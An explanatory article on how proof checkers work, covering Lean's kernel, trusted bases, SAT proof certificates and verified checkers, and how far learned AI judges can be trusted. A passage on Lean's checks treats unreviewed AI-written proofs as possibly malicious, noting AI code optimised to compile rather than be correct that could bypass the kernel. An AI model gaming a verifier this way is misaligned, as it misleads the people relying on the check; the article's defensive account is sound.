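# Small trusted proof checkers and learned AI judges as checkers of human work

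## What a checker's "yes" claims

Proof checking means deciding whether a piece of technical work, such as a mathematical proof, a computer program or a circuit design, is correct. For most of history people did this by reading, but two kinds of software now do part of it. One is a small formal program, such as the core of the Lean system, which accepts a proof only when every step obeys written rules that anyone can inspect. The other is a large AI model, which reads the work roughly as a referee would and gives an opinion. Both can answer "correct", and a reader who relies on that answer needs to know what it covers.

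AI systems now write technical work faster than people can read it, and other AI systems review it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. Within 24 hours it withdrew three preprints (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and notes that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal versions of the problems matched the originals. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 full-review papers at the conference AAAI-26 in less than a day. OpenAI's *First proof submissions* describes a back-and-forth in which ChatGPT helped verify another model's proofs.

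### One proof, two checkers

*The Arithmetic of Even and Odd Numbers*, a textbook chapter for future schoolteachers, proves in three ways that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The algebraic proof starts from the definitions that an even number has the form 2x and an odd number has the form 2x + 1, where x is a whole number. Two odd numbers 2n + 1 and 2m + 1 add up to 2n + 2m + 2 = 2(n + m + 1), which is even because n + m + 1 is a whole number. Another proof uses only last digits and goes through the 25 sums of two odd digits. The remaining proof is a picture that arranges each odd collection in pairs with one item left over, then pairs the two leftovers.

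A *learned judge* is a trained AI model that reads a piece of work and returns a verdict or score on its correctness. It accepts any of these texts unchanged. Someone pastes the proof into a prompt and asks whether it is right, and the model answers, with reasons if the prompt requests them.

Lean cannot use the texts. It is a *proof assistant*, software for writing statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them. Its *kernel*, the only part that determines whether a formal proof is valid, needs both a formal statement and a formal proof. For odd numbers, both already exist in Mathlib, the large community library of formal mathematics for Lean. In Mathlib, `Odd a` means that a = 2k + 1 for some k, and `Even a` is defined as a = r + r for some r. The formal statement, which appears in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity*, is `Odd a → Odd b → Even (a + b)`, which means that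 if a and b are odd, then a + b is even.

The formal proof has four lines and stays close to the algebraic one:

1. The opening line unpacks the two assumptions, so that the numbers become 2a + 1 and 2b + 1.
2. The next line offers a + b + 1 as the number r that the definition of `Even` requires. This leaves an equation to prove: (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = (a + b + 1) + (a + b + 1).
3. The proof then rewrites 2a as a + a and 2b as b + b.
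4. The last line reorders and regroups the terms until the two sides match.

These lines are instructions to helper programs, called tactics in Lean. The tactics build a fully explicit object called the proof term, which the kernel checks.

The formal statement in Mathlib is broader than the English one. It covers every semiring, a kind of number system with addition and multiplication but not always subtraction, and the whole numbers are one example. A separate formal version in basic arithmetic, *odd_add_odd*, covers only the natural numbers. If a checker accepts that version, it has not confirmed the claim for −3 + 5, which the textbook's algebraic proof does cover. A reader can notice this difference only by comparing the formal statement with the English one.

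### The vocabulary, with instances

A *checker* is any procedure that takes a piece of work and returns a verdict on it. An *acceptance* is the verdict that the work is correct.

A checker has *soundness* if it never accepts something false under its stated rules. For example, a sound kernel with sensible axioms would reject every attempt to prove that two odd whole numbers always have an odd sum, since 1 + 1 = 2. The rules include axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's documentation shows that a user who adds a single false axiom can prove 2 = 5, even though the kernel applies its rules correctly.

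Conversely, a checker is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct under its stated rules. A judge that rejected the pairing proof because it uses a picture where a referee might expect algebra would be incomplete. Lean's kernel is also very slightly incomplete. In a discussion on Lean's chat forum (van Doorn and Buzzard, 2019), van Doorn confirmed that the kernel does not accept some proofs that are valid in Lean's theory. He had never encountered one himself, and a user can always get such a proof accepted by adding a little more detail.

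For learned judges, a measured notion of what "yes" claims is more useful. Suppose a student trying to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even writes both numbers as 2k + 1, gets 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), and declares the theorem proved. The Axiom Academy, an online course, explains that a rigorous proof needs two different letters to keep the numbers independent. With one letter, the student has shown only that an odd number added to itself is even, which doesn't cover 3 + 5. The kernel cannot accept this as a proof of Mathlib's statement, because the statement has two separate numbers and the argument handles only one. A learned judge might catch the slip or miss it.

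The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong submissions that a checker accepts, measured on a stated set of submissions. If a judge accepted 14 of 200 flawed proofs of the odd-numbers theorem, its rate on that set would be 7%. A set with subtler mistakes would probably give a higher rate. The chance that a particular acceptance is wrong is a different figure, because it also depends on how many correct proofs the judge accepts. If the same judge also accepted 200 correct proofs, 14 of its 214 acceptances would be wrong, or about 6.5%. If it accepted only 20 correct proofs because there were only 20 to check, 14 of its 34 acceptances would be wrong, or about 41%.

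A *certificate* is a record that lets a separate program repeat the check. For the odd-numbers theorem, it is the proof term. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare this to cryptography, where an untrusted party does the hard search and a small trusted program checks the result. The check is the same whether a person, a tactic or an AI found the proof. Anyone who doubts Lean's kernel can export the proof term and run it through Nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. A judge's written explanation is not a certificate, because a person can read and weigh it but no program can replay it to confirm the verdict.

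The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to be correct. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing checkers, says this includes the soundness of Lean's logic, the program that implements it, and the underlying hardware and operating system. The trusted base also includes human reading. The Lean language reference describes increasingly strict checks against mistakes and tampering, but even the strictest assumes that the person who wrote the theorem statement made no error. If Mathlib had defined `Even a` as a = r for some r, every number would count as even, the theorem would be trivial, and the kernel would be right to accept it. For a learned judge, the trusted base includes the whole trained model, the prompt, and the software that runs the model.

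### Truth, validity and worth

A checker's "yes" can mean that the claim is true, that this argument for it is valid, or that the work is good or useful. The student's one-letter proof has a true claim but an invalid argument. Whether a proof is good or useful is a separate question. *The Arithmetic of Even and Odd Numbers* values the last-digit proof because it reinforces the ordinary method of addition, and the picture because it suits children who have not met algebra. The algebraic proof is the closest to what one mathematician would write for another, but it would be a poor lesson for second graders even though it is valid.

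If the kernel accepts a formal proof, the proof is valid, and if the rules and axioms are also sound, the formal statement is true. The written argument may still be unchecked. Mathlib's four lines establish the theorem independently of the textbook's last-digit proof, and the kernel would still accept them if one of that proof's 25 cases were wrong.

The kernel does not assess a result's worth. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes that a journal judges both whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean helps only with correctness, and it will certify a result as trivial as 17 + 18 = 35.

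Learned judges can at least try to assess whether a contribution is worthwhile. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) had six AI models score two versions of each of 218 Mathlib contributions, the one that human reviewers had sent back and the one they finally accepted. The models scored qualities such as clarity and good use of the existing library. In one case, the early version rebuilt a result that Mathlib already contained, and the final version replaced it with a single line. The best model scored the accepted version higher in 80.8% of cases and the weakest in 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores do track the reviewers' decisions, but they are unsteady, since between a fifth and nearly half of a judge's verdicts flipped when Caldwell ran it again on the same material.

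It is harder to tell which of the three questions a judge's bare "correct" answers than which one the kernel's does. If the odd-numbers theorem appeared many times in a model's training data, the model might accept the one-letter proof because the conclusion is familiar. Someone who asked whether the proof is valid would then get an answer about whether the theorem is true. Asking the model for the first invalid step makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

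Both checkers may return only "accept" or "reject", so the answer alone doesn't show which kind of checker produced it. The kernel's answer can be trusted because a person can read its rules and anyone can recheck the proof term. Trust in the judge's answer depends on its past performance, if anyone has measured it, on submissions that may or may not resemble the current one.

### Rejecting a proof and refuting a claim

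Suppose the second line of the Lean proof had a + b where a + b + 1 belongs. The remaining equation would be false and Lean would reject the proof, but the theorem would still be true. A kernel's rejection means only that this formal proof failed. To refute a claim in Lean, someone has to supply a proof that the claim is false, and Lean has to accept it. For example, the counterexample 1 + 1 = 2 is enough to refute the claim that two odd numbers always have an odd sum.

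Lean's tactic `decide`, which tries to settle a statement by calculation, gives one error message when it proves the statement false and another when it cannot complete the calculation. The Lean reference shows the first kind for the statement 1 ≠ 1, with a message that the statement has been proved false. The second kind reports only that the tactic failed.

The distinction is easy to lose when software does the translating. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, had an AI turn proposed answers to mathematics problems into Lean statements, which an automated prover then tried to prove. An attempt could fail because the answer was wrong, the translation was not valid Lean, the library lacked a needed fact, or time ran out. With a small translation model, Lean proved some answer for only 28% of the problems, yet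 the answer that the problem-solving model gave most often was right about 91% of the time. Even if all of its wrong answers fell among the problems without a proof, roughly seven in eight of those problems had a right answer that Lean never confirmed. *Magenta* (2026) points out that a system repairing its own proofs needs a new argument if the mathematics is false but should rewrite the same argument if the coding is bad, and the rejection alone does not show which is needed.

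A learned judge's "no", by contrast, usually means that the judge found an error in the work, and that finding can be wrong even when Lean is part of the procedure. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check proofs in ordinary language, experts found 56 of 137 proofs fully correct. The system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

Other objections hold up. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had an AI check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was his own paper, where the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed certain objects. The theorem still seems to hold once the description is corrected, so the AI had found a bad proof of a claim that is probably true. Some of the other flags were counterexamples that refute stated theorems. A reader can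 check a counterexample without trusting the judge, and Castillo-Ramirez could check one in a few minutes.

He does not treat the AI's failure to find errors in a paper as anything like a Lean certificate. Tim Gehrunger's figures in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) show how hard such a result is to interpret. In a study he took part in, an OpenAI model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 mathematics papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from the next two months. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also allows that models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that an AI helped write, in which case the model missed some errors in the later papers.

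## How a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof

A kernel must keep false theorems out even when the software around it is large and has many bugs. In the 1960s and 1970s, Robin Milner at Stanford and then Edinburgh, and N. G. de Bruijn in Eindhoven, each worked out a way to do this. HOL Light and Isabelle descend from Milner's design, and Rocq and Lean follow de Bruijn's.

### Milner's theorems and de Bruijn's proof objects

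Milner's *Logic for Computable Functions* (1972) describes a program that let users build formal proofs about computable functions. The program is now called Stanford LCF, after the initials of the logic. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, it kept every proof in memory, so large proofs ran out of space, and users could not easily add their own proof commands.

Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, kept theorems in memory but discarded their proofs. Gordon compares it to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier steps to make room for later ones. To guarantee that every stored theorem had been proved, Milner used the type system of a new programming language, ML. ML programs can handle theorems as a type of data, like numbers or text, but only a few primitive functions can create them. Some of these functions supply the axioms. The others are inference rules, which take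 existing theorems and return a new one. Users can write any program on top of these functions, but ML's type checker rejects code that tries to make a theorem another way. The original accounts are Gordon, Milner and colleagues (1978), in *A Metalanguage for Interactive Proof in LCF*, and Gordon, Wadsworth and Milner (1979), in *Edinburgh LCF*.

In a system of this kind, a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" takes five function calls. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the formulas to the left of ⊢ are assumptions:

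1. Assume p ∧ q, which gives p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q.
2. Take the right half, which gives p ∧ q ⊢ q.
3. Take the left half, which gives p ∧ q ⊢ p.
4. Join the two results, which gives p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p.
5. Turn the assumption into a condition, which gives ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p.

If a user joins the halves in the wrong order at step 4, the system produces p ∧ q → p ∧ q, which is a true theorem but not the one the user wanted.

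Afterwards the system holds the final theorem but no record of the five steps. Paulson (2022), in *Memories*, borrows Talia Ringer's phrase "ephemeral proof objects" for this. The kernel never creates proof objects, but it could, because only a small, closed-off part of the code can carry out proof steps. A developer who wanted a certificate could make each primitive function write its step to a file.

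De Bruijn began work on Automath, a formal language for mathematics, in the second half of the 1960s, and his paper "The Mathematical Language AUTOMATH, Its Usage and Some of its Extensions" appeared in 1970. According to *The design of Automath*, the system stored proofs as objects from the start, and its checker only checks proofs it is given, without trying to invent mathematics or construct proofs. To test the system on a whole book, van Benthem Jutting translated Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a textbook of elementary mathematics, into about 500 pages of Automath and verified the result.

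In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) considers a sceptical reader who is given computer files said to contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is too long to read. Pollack divides the problem of whether to believe the claim into a formal question, whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated logic, and an informal one, whether the derived formula really means Fermat's Last Theorem.

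A machine can check whether a formal proof is valid. The reader needs a simple checker that confirms each step against a rule and does no searching. The checker is much shorter than the proof, so the reader can study the checker instead. A person must still judge whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, but that requires reading only the statement, its assumptions, and the definitions it relies on. Pollack suggests combining the two designs by writing the simple checker in Milner's style, so that very few of its lines are critical.

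### One proof, node by node

In Lean a proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Freer and Subramanian use the swap of p and q as an example. With the parts that Lean normally hides written out, the proof term is:

`fun (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)`

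The term is a function that takes a proof `h` of p ∧ q. `And.right` and `And.left` extract proofs of q and p from `h`. `And.intro` takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a proof of their conjunction.

The kernel treats the term as a tree and works out a type for each node. Most of the work here uses the rule for applying a function to an argument. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, gives a slightly more general form of it:

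If f has type ∀ x : α. β and a has type α, both in the context Γ, then f a has type β[x ↦ a] in Γ, where β[x ↦ a] is β with a substituted for x.

Γ is the list of variables in use and their types. The rule means that if f expects an input of type α, and a has type α, then f applied to a has type β, with a substituted for x. For the swap, the kernel does the following:

| Part of the term | Rule | Type |
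|---|---|---|
| `h` | Variable: use the type that came with `h` | p ∧ q |
| `And.right p q h` | Application: the function expects p ∧ q, and `h` has that type | q |
| `And.left p q h` | Application: the same test | p |
| `And.intro` | Constant: look up the type that the kernel has already checked | for all propositions a and b, a → b → a ∧ b |
| `And.intro q p` | Application, twice: put q for a and p for b | q → p → q ∧ p |
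| `And.intro q p (And.right p q h)` | Application: expects a proof of q and gets one | p → q ∧ p |
| The whole body | Application: expects a proof of p and gets one | q ∧ p |
| `fun (h : p ∧ q) => ...` | Function: confirm that p ∧ q is a type, then add it as the input | p ∧ q → q ∧ p |

The kernel then compares the type in the last row with the theorem statement. They match, so it accepts the proof.

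Suppose the author puts `And.left p q h` where `And.right p q h` belongs. `And.intro q p` needs a proof of q as its first argument but is given a proof of p. The kernel rejects the term at that node because p and q are unrelated variables and do not match. An author might instead write `And.intro p q (And.left p q h) (And.right p q h)`. Every node of this term passes, because it is a valid proof of p ∧ q → p ∧ q. The kernel rejects it only when it finally compares what the term proves with the statement.

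Two types can match without being written identically. The kernel may replace a name by its definition or carry out a calculation, so it treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same number. This comparison, which Lean's developers call definitional equality, is much harder than the rest of the check. In the worst case, it takes an amount of computation that Carneiro calls "galactically large", and the kernel depends on rules of thumb about which definition to expand next. For some unusual terms the computation never ends. Carneiro's own checker stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls, a limit that was high enough for all of Mathlib. Because the checker rejects any proof that exceeds this limit, it may reject a valid proof, but the limit doesn't make it accept an invalid one.

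### Why the search can stay outside the trusted base

The kernel checks every node of the finished term, so it does not matter how a tactic or a language model found the term. As Lean's manual points out, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten soundness. The tactic may fail to produce a term, or produce a bad one that the kernel rejects.

*Type Checking in Lean 4* gives the example of Aesop, a library that searches for proofs. Aesop uses a data type that Lean's logic forbids, which Lean allows only in code marked as unsafe. Users can still export and check the proofs Aesop finds, because the forbidden data type is part of the search program and does not appear in the proofs.

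Milner's design gives the same protection in a different way. A language model could write ML code for an LCF-style system, but even very strange code could make theorems only by calling the primitive functions.

This argument applies only once a term has reached an intact kernel. Lean's tactics are programs that run on the user's computer, and a hostile one could interfere with the record of what the kernel has accepted. A user who does not export the proof also relies on the parser and the elaborator, the parts of Lean that turn the user's text into kernel terms.

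### What a small kernel buys

Freer and Subramanian put Lean's kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. HOL Light's kernel and the usual checkers for Metamath, a system built on little more than symbol substitution, are far shorter. Much of the difference comes from how much each system handles outside its kernel. Lean's kernel, for example, checks types such as lists and trees itself. Gordon recounts that in the HOL family, a tool outside the kernel turns descriptions of these types into primitive definitions, so the kernel needs no special rules for them.

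According to Carneiro, Lean's designers wanted a simpler system than Rocq. Rocq lets users write recursive functions directly, so its kernel needs a complicated test to confirm that the recursion is legitimate. That test has been a source of soundness bugs in Rocq. Lean avoids it by generating a standard recursion principle for each type.

The main benefit of a small kernel is that people can read it and write another one. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that a capable amateur can write a checker, though it takes more than an afternoon. Pollack reports J Moore's remark that for years the code of an older prover, NQTHM, was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

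The complexity of the logic matters as well as the size of the program, because the reader has to understand both. Pollack counted 108 rules, plus several pages of side conditions, in the logic of another proof assistant, Nuprl, and considered it less suitable for that reason. Carneiro's core typing relation for Lean has 13 rules, but one is a general slot for extra equations, which brings in much of the complexity of inductive types.

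A small kernel can also be slow. In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another number, so one million is zero with the successor function applied a million times. Lean 4's kernel uses fast built-in arithmetic instead, which makes large calculations practical but adds an arithmetic library to the trusted base. Carneiro reports that some soundness bugs were introduced when Lean 4 added features like this for speed.

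Even with a perfect ten-line kernel, the software that displays the theorem must also be correct, because the kernel works on trees and people read text. Pollack observes that discussions of LCF-style systems often overlook this.

### The logical limit

No one can remove the remaining doubt by proving in Lean that Lean's kernel never accepts a false statement. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. A proof in Lean, with no extra assumptions, that the kernel never accepts a contradiction would prove Lean's consistency, so the existence of such a proof would show that Lean was inconsistent.

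One can still prove that a program follows Lean's written rules, and Carneiro has done this for parts of his checker. Concluding that the program never accepts a contradiction also requires assuming that the rules are consistent, an assumption that only a stronger system can support.

Carneiro's earlier work showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent with the added assumption that any finite number of inaccessible cardinals exist. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove they exist. Carneiro's proof does not apply directly to Lean 4, which treats some types differently, but work by Sebastian Ullrich covers part of the gap.

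Mathematicians already rely on ZFC, so the extra assumption is probably a small part of the risk in accepting any one proof. Faults in the hardware and system software are a more ordinary worry. Pollack considers formally verifying all of it, down to the processor, but finds this circular, because the verification would be another enormous proof that needs a trusted checker. He thinks the practical answer is to repeat the check on independent platforms. A bug in one computer could conceivably cause a false acceptance, but he finds it incredible that independent platforms would make the same mistake.

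### Lean's four checks

Lean's manual describes four checks of increasing strictness, and which one to use depends on where the proof came from. The manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the computer. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class, though the model need not intend harm. Freer and Subramanian mention AI-written code that is optimised to compile rather than to be correct, and such code could bypass the kernel by accident.

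The editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks guard against unfinished proofs and accidental bugs in tactics. They also guard against `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, but only within the theorem itself. The ticks still appear if the theorem uses a lemma whose proof is `sorry`.

**Printed axioms.** The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from its lemmas. Most of Mathlib needs only Lean's three standard ones:

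- `propext`, which makes logically equivalent propositions equal
- `Quot.sound`, which makes related objects equal when a construction groups them together
- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any type that has one

A hidden `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`, and an axiom that the author has added appears under its own name.

The tool `lean4checker` replays compiled proofs by reading them from disk and running them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a tactic added to Lean's records without a check, as well as bugs in how Lean manages those records. The replay is reliable only if the files are well formed, and a skilled attacker could forge them. An attacker might not need to forge anything, because building a Lean project runs the author's code with the user's permissions.

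Comparator is a tool for checking proofs that may be malicious. The person who wants the theorem proved writes its statement in a trusted challenge file, and the solver supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two statements and all the definitions they use, checks the axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel.

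The comparison also covers basic definitions that the kernel treats specially, such as addition. These matter, Carneiro explains, because the kernel applies its fast arithmetic to anything called `Nat.add` without checking that the definition is addition, so someone who replaced Lean's basic library could exploit the mismatch.

Lean's *Comparator* documentation gives three guarantees for a successful run:

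1. The solution proves the same statement as the challenge.
2. It uses no axioms beyond those on a list that the user has approved.
3. Lean's kernel accepts it.

These guarantees depend on several assumptions. The challenge file's imports and the project's build settings must be trustworthy. The user must not have compiled the solution, or any other suspect file, beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge. The sandbox and export programs must be installed, the sandbox must contain the code run inside it, and the user must not run Comparator from a privileged account. Lean's kernel must be correct. Users can rely less on the kernel by turning on Nanoda, the independent checker, since a false proof would then have to get past both programs.

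According to the manual, Lean's logic must also be sound, Comparator's code must work, and the challenge must match what its author meant. If the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, someone has to judge whether the one supplied is fair.

Lean's advice on when to use Comparator has become stricter as AI provers have improved. The manual once reserved Comparator for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards, and a later version added unaligned AI to the examples. The newer wording recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious. Under the manual's definition of malicious, that includes an AI proof that nobody has read, so the blue ticks are not enough for such a proof.

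### Native evaluation

Some proofs depend on calculations that would take the kernel too long. For these, Lean offers native evaluation, which compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the result as an axiom. Anyone relying on the proof must then trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

Native evaluation also requires trusting any replacement code. Lean lets programmers attach a fast version to a function, and the compiler uses that version without proof that it agrees with the original. Suppose a library defines a primality test correctly but attaches a fast version that wrongly returns "true" for 91. Native evaluation would then prove that 91 is prime, while the kernel, using the original definition, could prove that it is not, since 91 = 7 × 13. From this contradiction, a user could prove any statement. Carneiro calls the general feature "unsound by design",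 leaves it out of his checker, and notes that Mathlib avoids it too.

According to the manual, there is less concern about well-tested tactics that use native evaluation internally, such as `bv_decide`, which settles questions about fixed-length bit strings. These tactics enlarge the trusted base, but it is fixed and people have vetted it.

Lean can print the axioms a proof depends on, and these show whether the proof relied on compiled code (native evaluation). Up to Lean 4.28, every such proof listed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, which did not identify the calculations involved. Since version 4.29, `bv_decide` and the native form of `decide` add a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see exactly which results the kernel did not check. Independent checkers cannot repeat these calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so an author who wants a proof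 checked independently has to avoid native evaluation.

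## Solver certificates and type checkers

Lean's tactic `bv_decide` uses a SAT solver for the hard part of a question about bit strings. A SAT solver checks whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true or false to its variables makes the whole formula true. Engineers also use these solvers outside proof assistants, often to show that a design has no bad case. Some solvers produce a certificate for that answer. Users of other solvers, and of most programming languages' type checkers, have to trust the whole program.

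### Comparing two circuits

An engineer who makes a circuit smaller or faster needs to confirm that it still computes the same outputs. Even a circuit with no memory, whose outputs depend only on its current inputs, can have too many possible inputs to test. One that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits and so about 18 quintillion possible inputs. Simulation tests only a sample of them, and Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) point out in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* that a sample can miss malicious logic that only a rare input activates.

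The standard alternative, which lecture notes from TU Graz (2023) set out, turns the comparison into a SAT problem:

1. Feed the same inputs to both circuits. Connect each pair of matching outputs to an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ, and combine the XOR gates with an OR gate. The final output is 1 only when the circuits disagree.
2. Translate the joined circuit into clauses. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or". Each wire becomes a variable, and each gate becomes a few clauses that describe its behaviour.
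3. Add the requirement that the final output is 1, and ask the solver whether all the clauses can be true together.

Suppose one circuit computes f = NOT(a AND b) and its replacement computes g = (NOT a) OR (NOT b). With each circuit treated as a single gate, the clauses are:

1. f or a
2. f or b
3. not f or not a or not b
4. g or a
5. g or b
6. not g or not a or not b
7. f or g
8. not f or not g

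Clauses 1 and 2 mean that if f is 0, then a and b are both 1. Clause 3 means that if f is 1, at least one of a and b is 0. The clauses for g have the same form, because g is also 0 only when both inputs are 1. Clauses 7 and 8 require f and g to differ.

Suppose a is 0. Clause 1 then requires f to be 1 and clause 4 requires g to be 1, but clause 8 rules out both being 1. So a must be 1. The same argument with clauses 2, 5 and 8 shows that b must be 1. Clause 3 then requires f to be 0 and clause 6 requires g to be 0, but clause 7 requires at least one of them to be 1. This contradiction means that no input makes the circuits differ, so they are equivalent.

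If the engineer had mistakenly used AND instead of OR in the second circuit, the solver could have returned a = 1 and b = 0. Anyone can work out that f is 1 and g is 0 with these inputs, so nobody needs to trust the solver when it finds a difference.

### How a solver logs its proof

An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no such example. SAT solvers are complicated programs tuned for speed, and a bug could make one miss an input that satisfies the formula. A solver can make its answer checkable by writing down the clauses it derives. In the circuit example, those are "a", "b" and the empty clause, which can never be true because it has no options left.

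The most common format for these logs is DRAT. If the variables a and b have the numbers 1 and 2, the DRAT proof for the circuits has three lines, each ending in a zero:

```
1 0
2 0
0
```

To check a new clause, a DRAT checker assumes that everything in it is false. It then looks for a clause with only one option left, makes that option true, and repeats. If this process, called unit propagation, reaches a clause with no options left, the new clause follows from the earlier ones. For the first line, the checker assumes that a is 0 and reaches the contradiction between clauses 1, 4 and 8.

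DRAT also allows a solver to add some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, provided they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers need this to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation, for example. The rule is called RAT, short for resolution asymmetric tautology:

A solver may add a clause C to the formula F if C contains a suitable literal l (a variable or its negation). The literal is suitable if, for every clause D in F that contains "not l", combining C with the rest of D gives a clause that passes the unit propagation test.

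To see why this is safe, suppose a solution of F makes C false. Changing one variable so that l is true makes C true as well. The change can only break clauses that contain "not l", and the test guarantees that each of those contains something else that is true, so the formula still has a solution. Deleting a clause cannot remove solutions, so DRAT lets solvers delete clauses freely to save memory and time.

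Checking DRAT can be slow because the checker has to find the right clauses for each step, and a single step may involve thousands of them. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced the LRAT format, which lists those clauses as hints. The circuit proof becomes:

```
9 1 0 1 4 8 0
10 2 0 2 5 8 0
11 0 9 10 3 6 7 0
```

The first line adds clause 9, which is "a", and lists clauses 1, 4 and 8 as hints. The last line adds the empty clause, with the two new clauses and clauses 3, 6 and 7 as hints. An LRAT checker follows the hints in order and does no searching.

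A separate program, such as drat-trim, usually reads the solver's DRAT proof and works out the hints. Nobody has to trust that program either. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that it might even turn a faulty DRAT proof into a valid LRAT proof, which is harmless because the final checker verifies the LRAT proof against the original formula.

### Verified checkers

Even a small checker can be wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found that the unverified LRAT checker lrat-check could accept a final step with no hints. It therefore accepted a "proof" that the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" are contradictory, although setting y to 1 satisfies both. He also found that drat-trim read −010 as −8, following a programming convention in which a leading zero marks base 8, so it accepted a one-line proof that a satisfiable formula had no solution.

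Formally proving the checker correct can rule out such errors. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote an LRAT checker in Coq, now called Rocq, and proved that whenever it returns "true", the formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem covers every proof file, including one from a buggy solver or a dishonest person.

A theorem about a checking procedure doesn't cover the other software needed to run it. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, list the usual gaps: the tool that turns the verified procedure into ordinary code, the code that reads the files, and the compiler. Their checker, cake_lpr, closes these gaps. They wrote it in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that if the resulting machine code prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the input file contains a formula that has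 no solution. The remaining trusted base includes HOL4 and the formal descriptions of the processor and file system.

The theorem should also cover the message the checker prints. Philipp tested an early version of his verified checker by swapping the instructions that ended the program after an acceptance and after a rejection. The altered program still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. His formal proof had covered only the check, so he extended it to cover the message.

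Verified checkers are now fast enough for routine use. Tan and colleagues tested several on proofs for 102 unsatisfiable problems from a 2019 solver competition. The program that adds hints ran out of time on five. cake_lpr checked all of the other 97, while the Coq checker managed only 36. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* rules for 2026 require every solver in the main track to output proofs of unsatisfiability for a verified checker. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) states that a problem counts as unsolved if its proof takes too long to check.

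With a verified checker, it doesn't matter who wrote the solver. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI write solvers for 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 each. One solver identifies formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and determines that they would require more rooks than there are rows. It must write this argument as proof steps, which the checker can confirm without any information about rooks.

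Checking takes time, sometimes more than solving. On a score that combines speed with the number of problems solved, the AI-written solvers did 12 times better on average than the best earlier competition winner for each problem family. When the score included checking time, they did 5 times better. In one family, the solver went from 917 times better to more than three times worse, because it used a quick way of writing proofs that took a long time to check.

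### A 200-terabyte proof

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they cannot. A split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

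The encoding gives each number a variable, which is true if the number goes in one group and false if it goes in the other. Each triple produces two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, these are "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅", which together prevent all three numbers from being in the same group. The formula for 7,825 has 18,944 clauses.

A computer can check a valid split of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second. Showing that no valid split exists up to 7,825 took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or about two days on a cluster with 800 cores. The team divided the problem into a million cases and had a solver produce a DRAT proof for each. They also needed proofs that their initial simplifications were legitimate and that the million cases covered every possibility.

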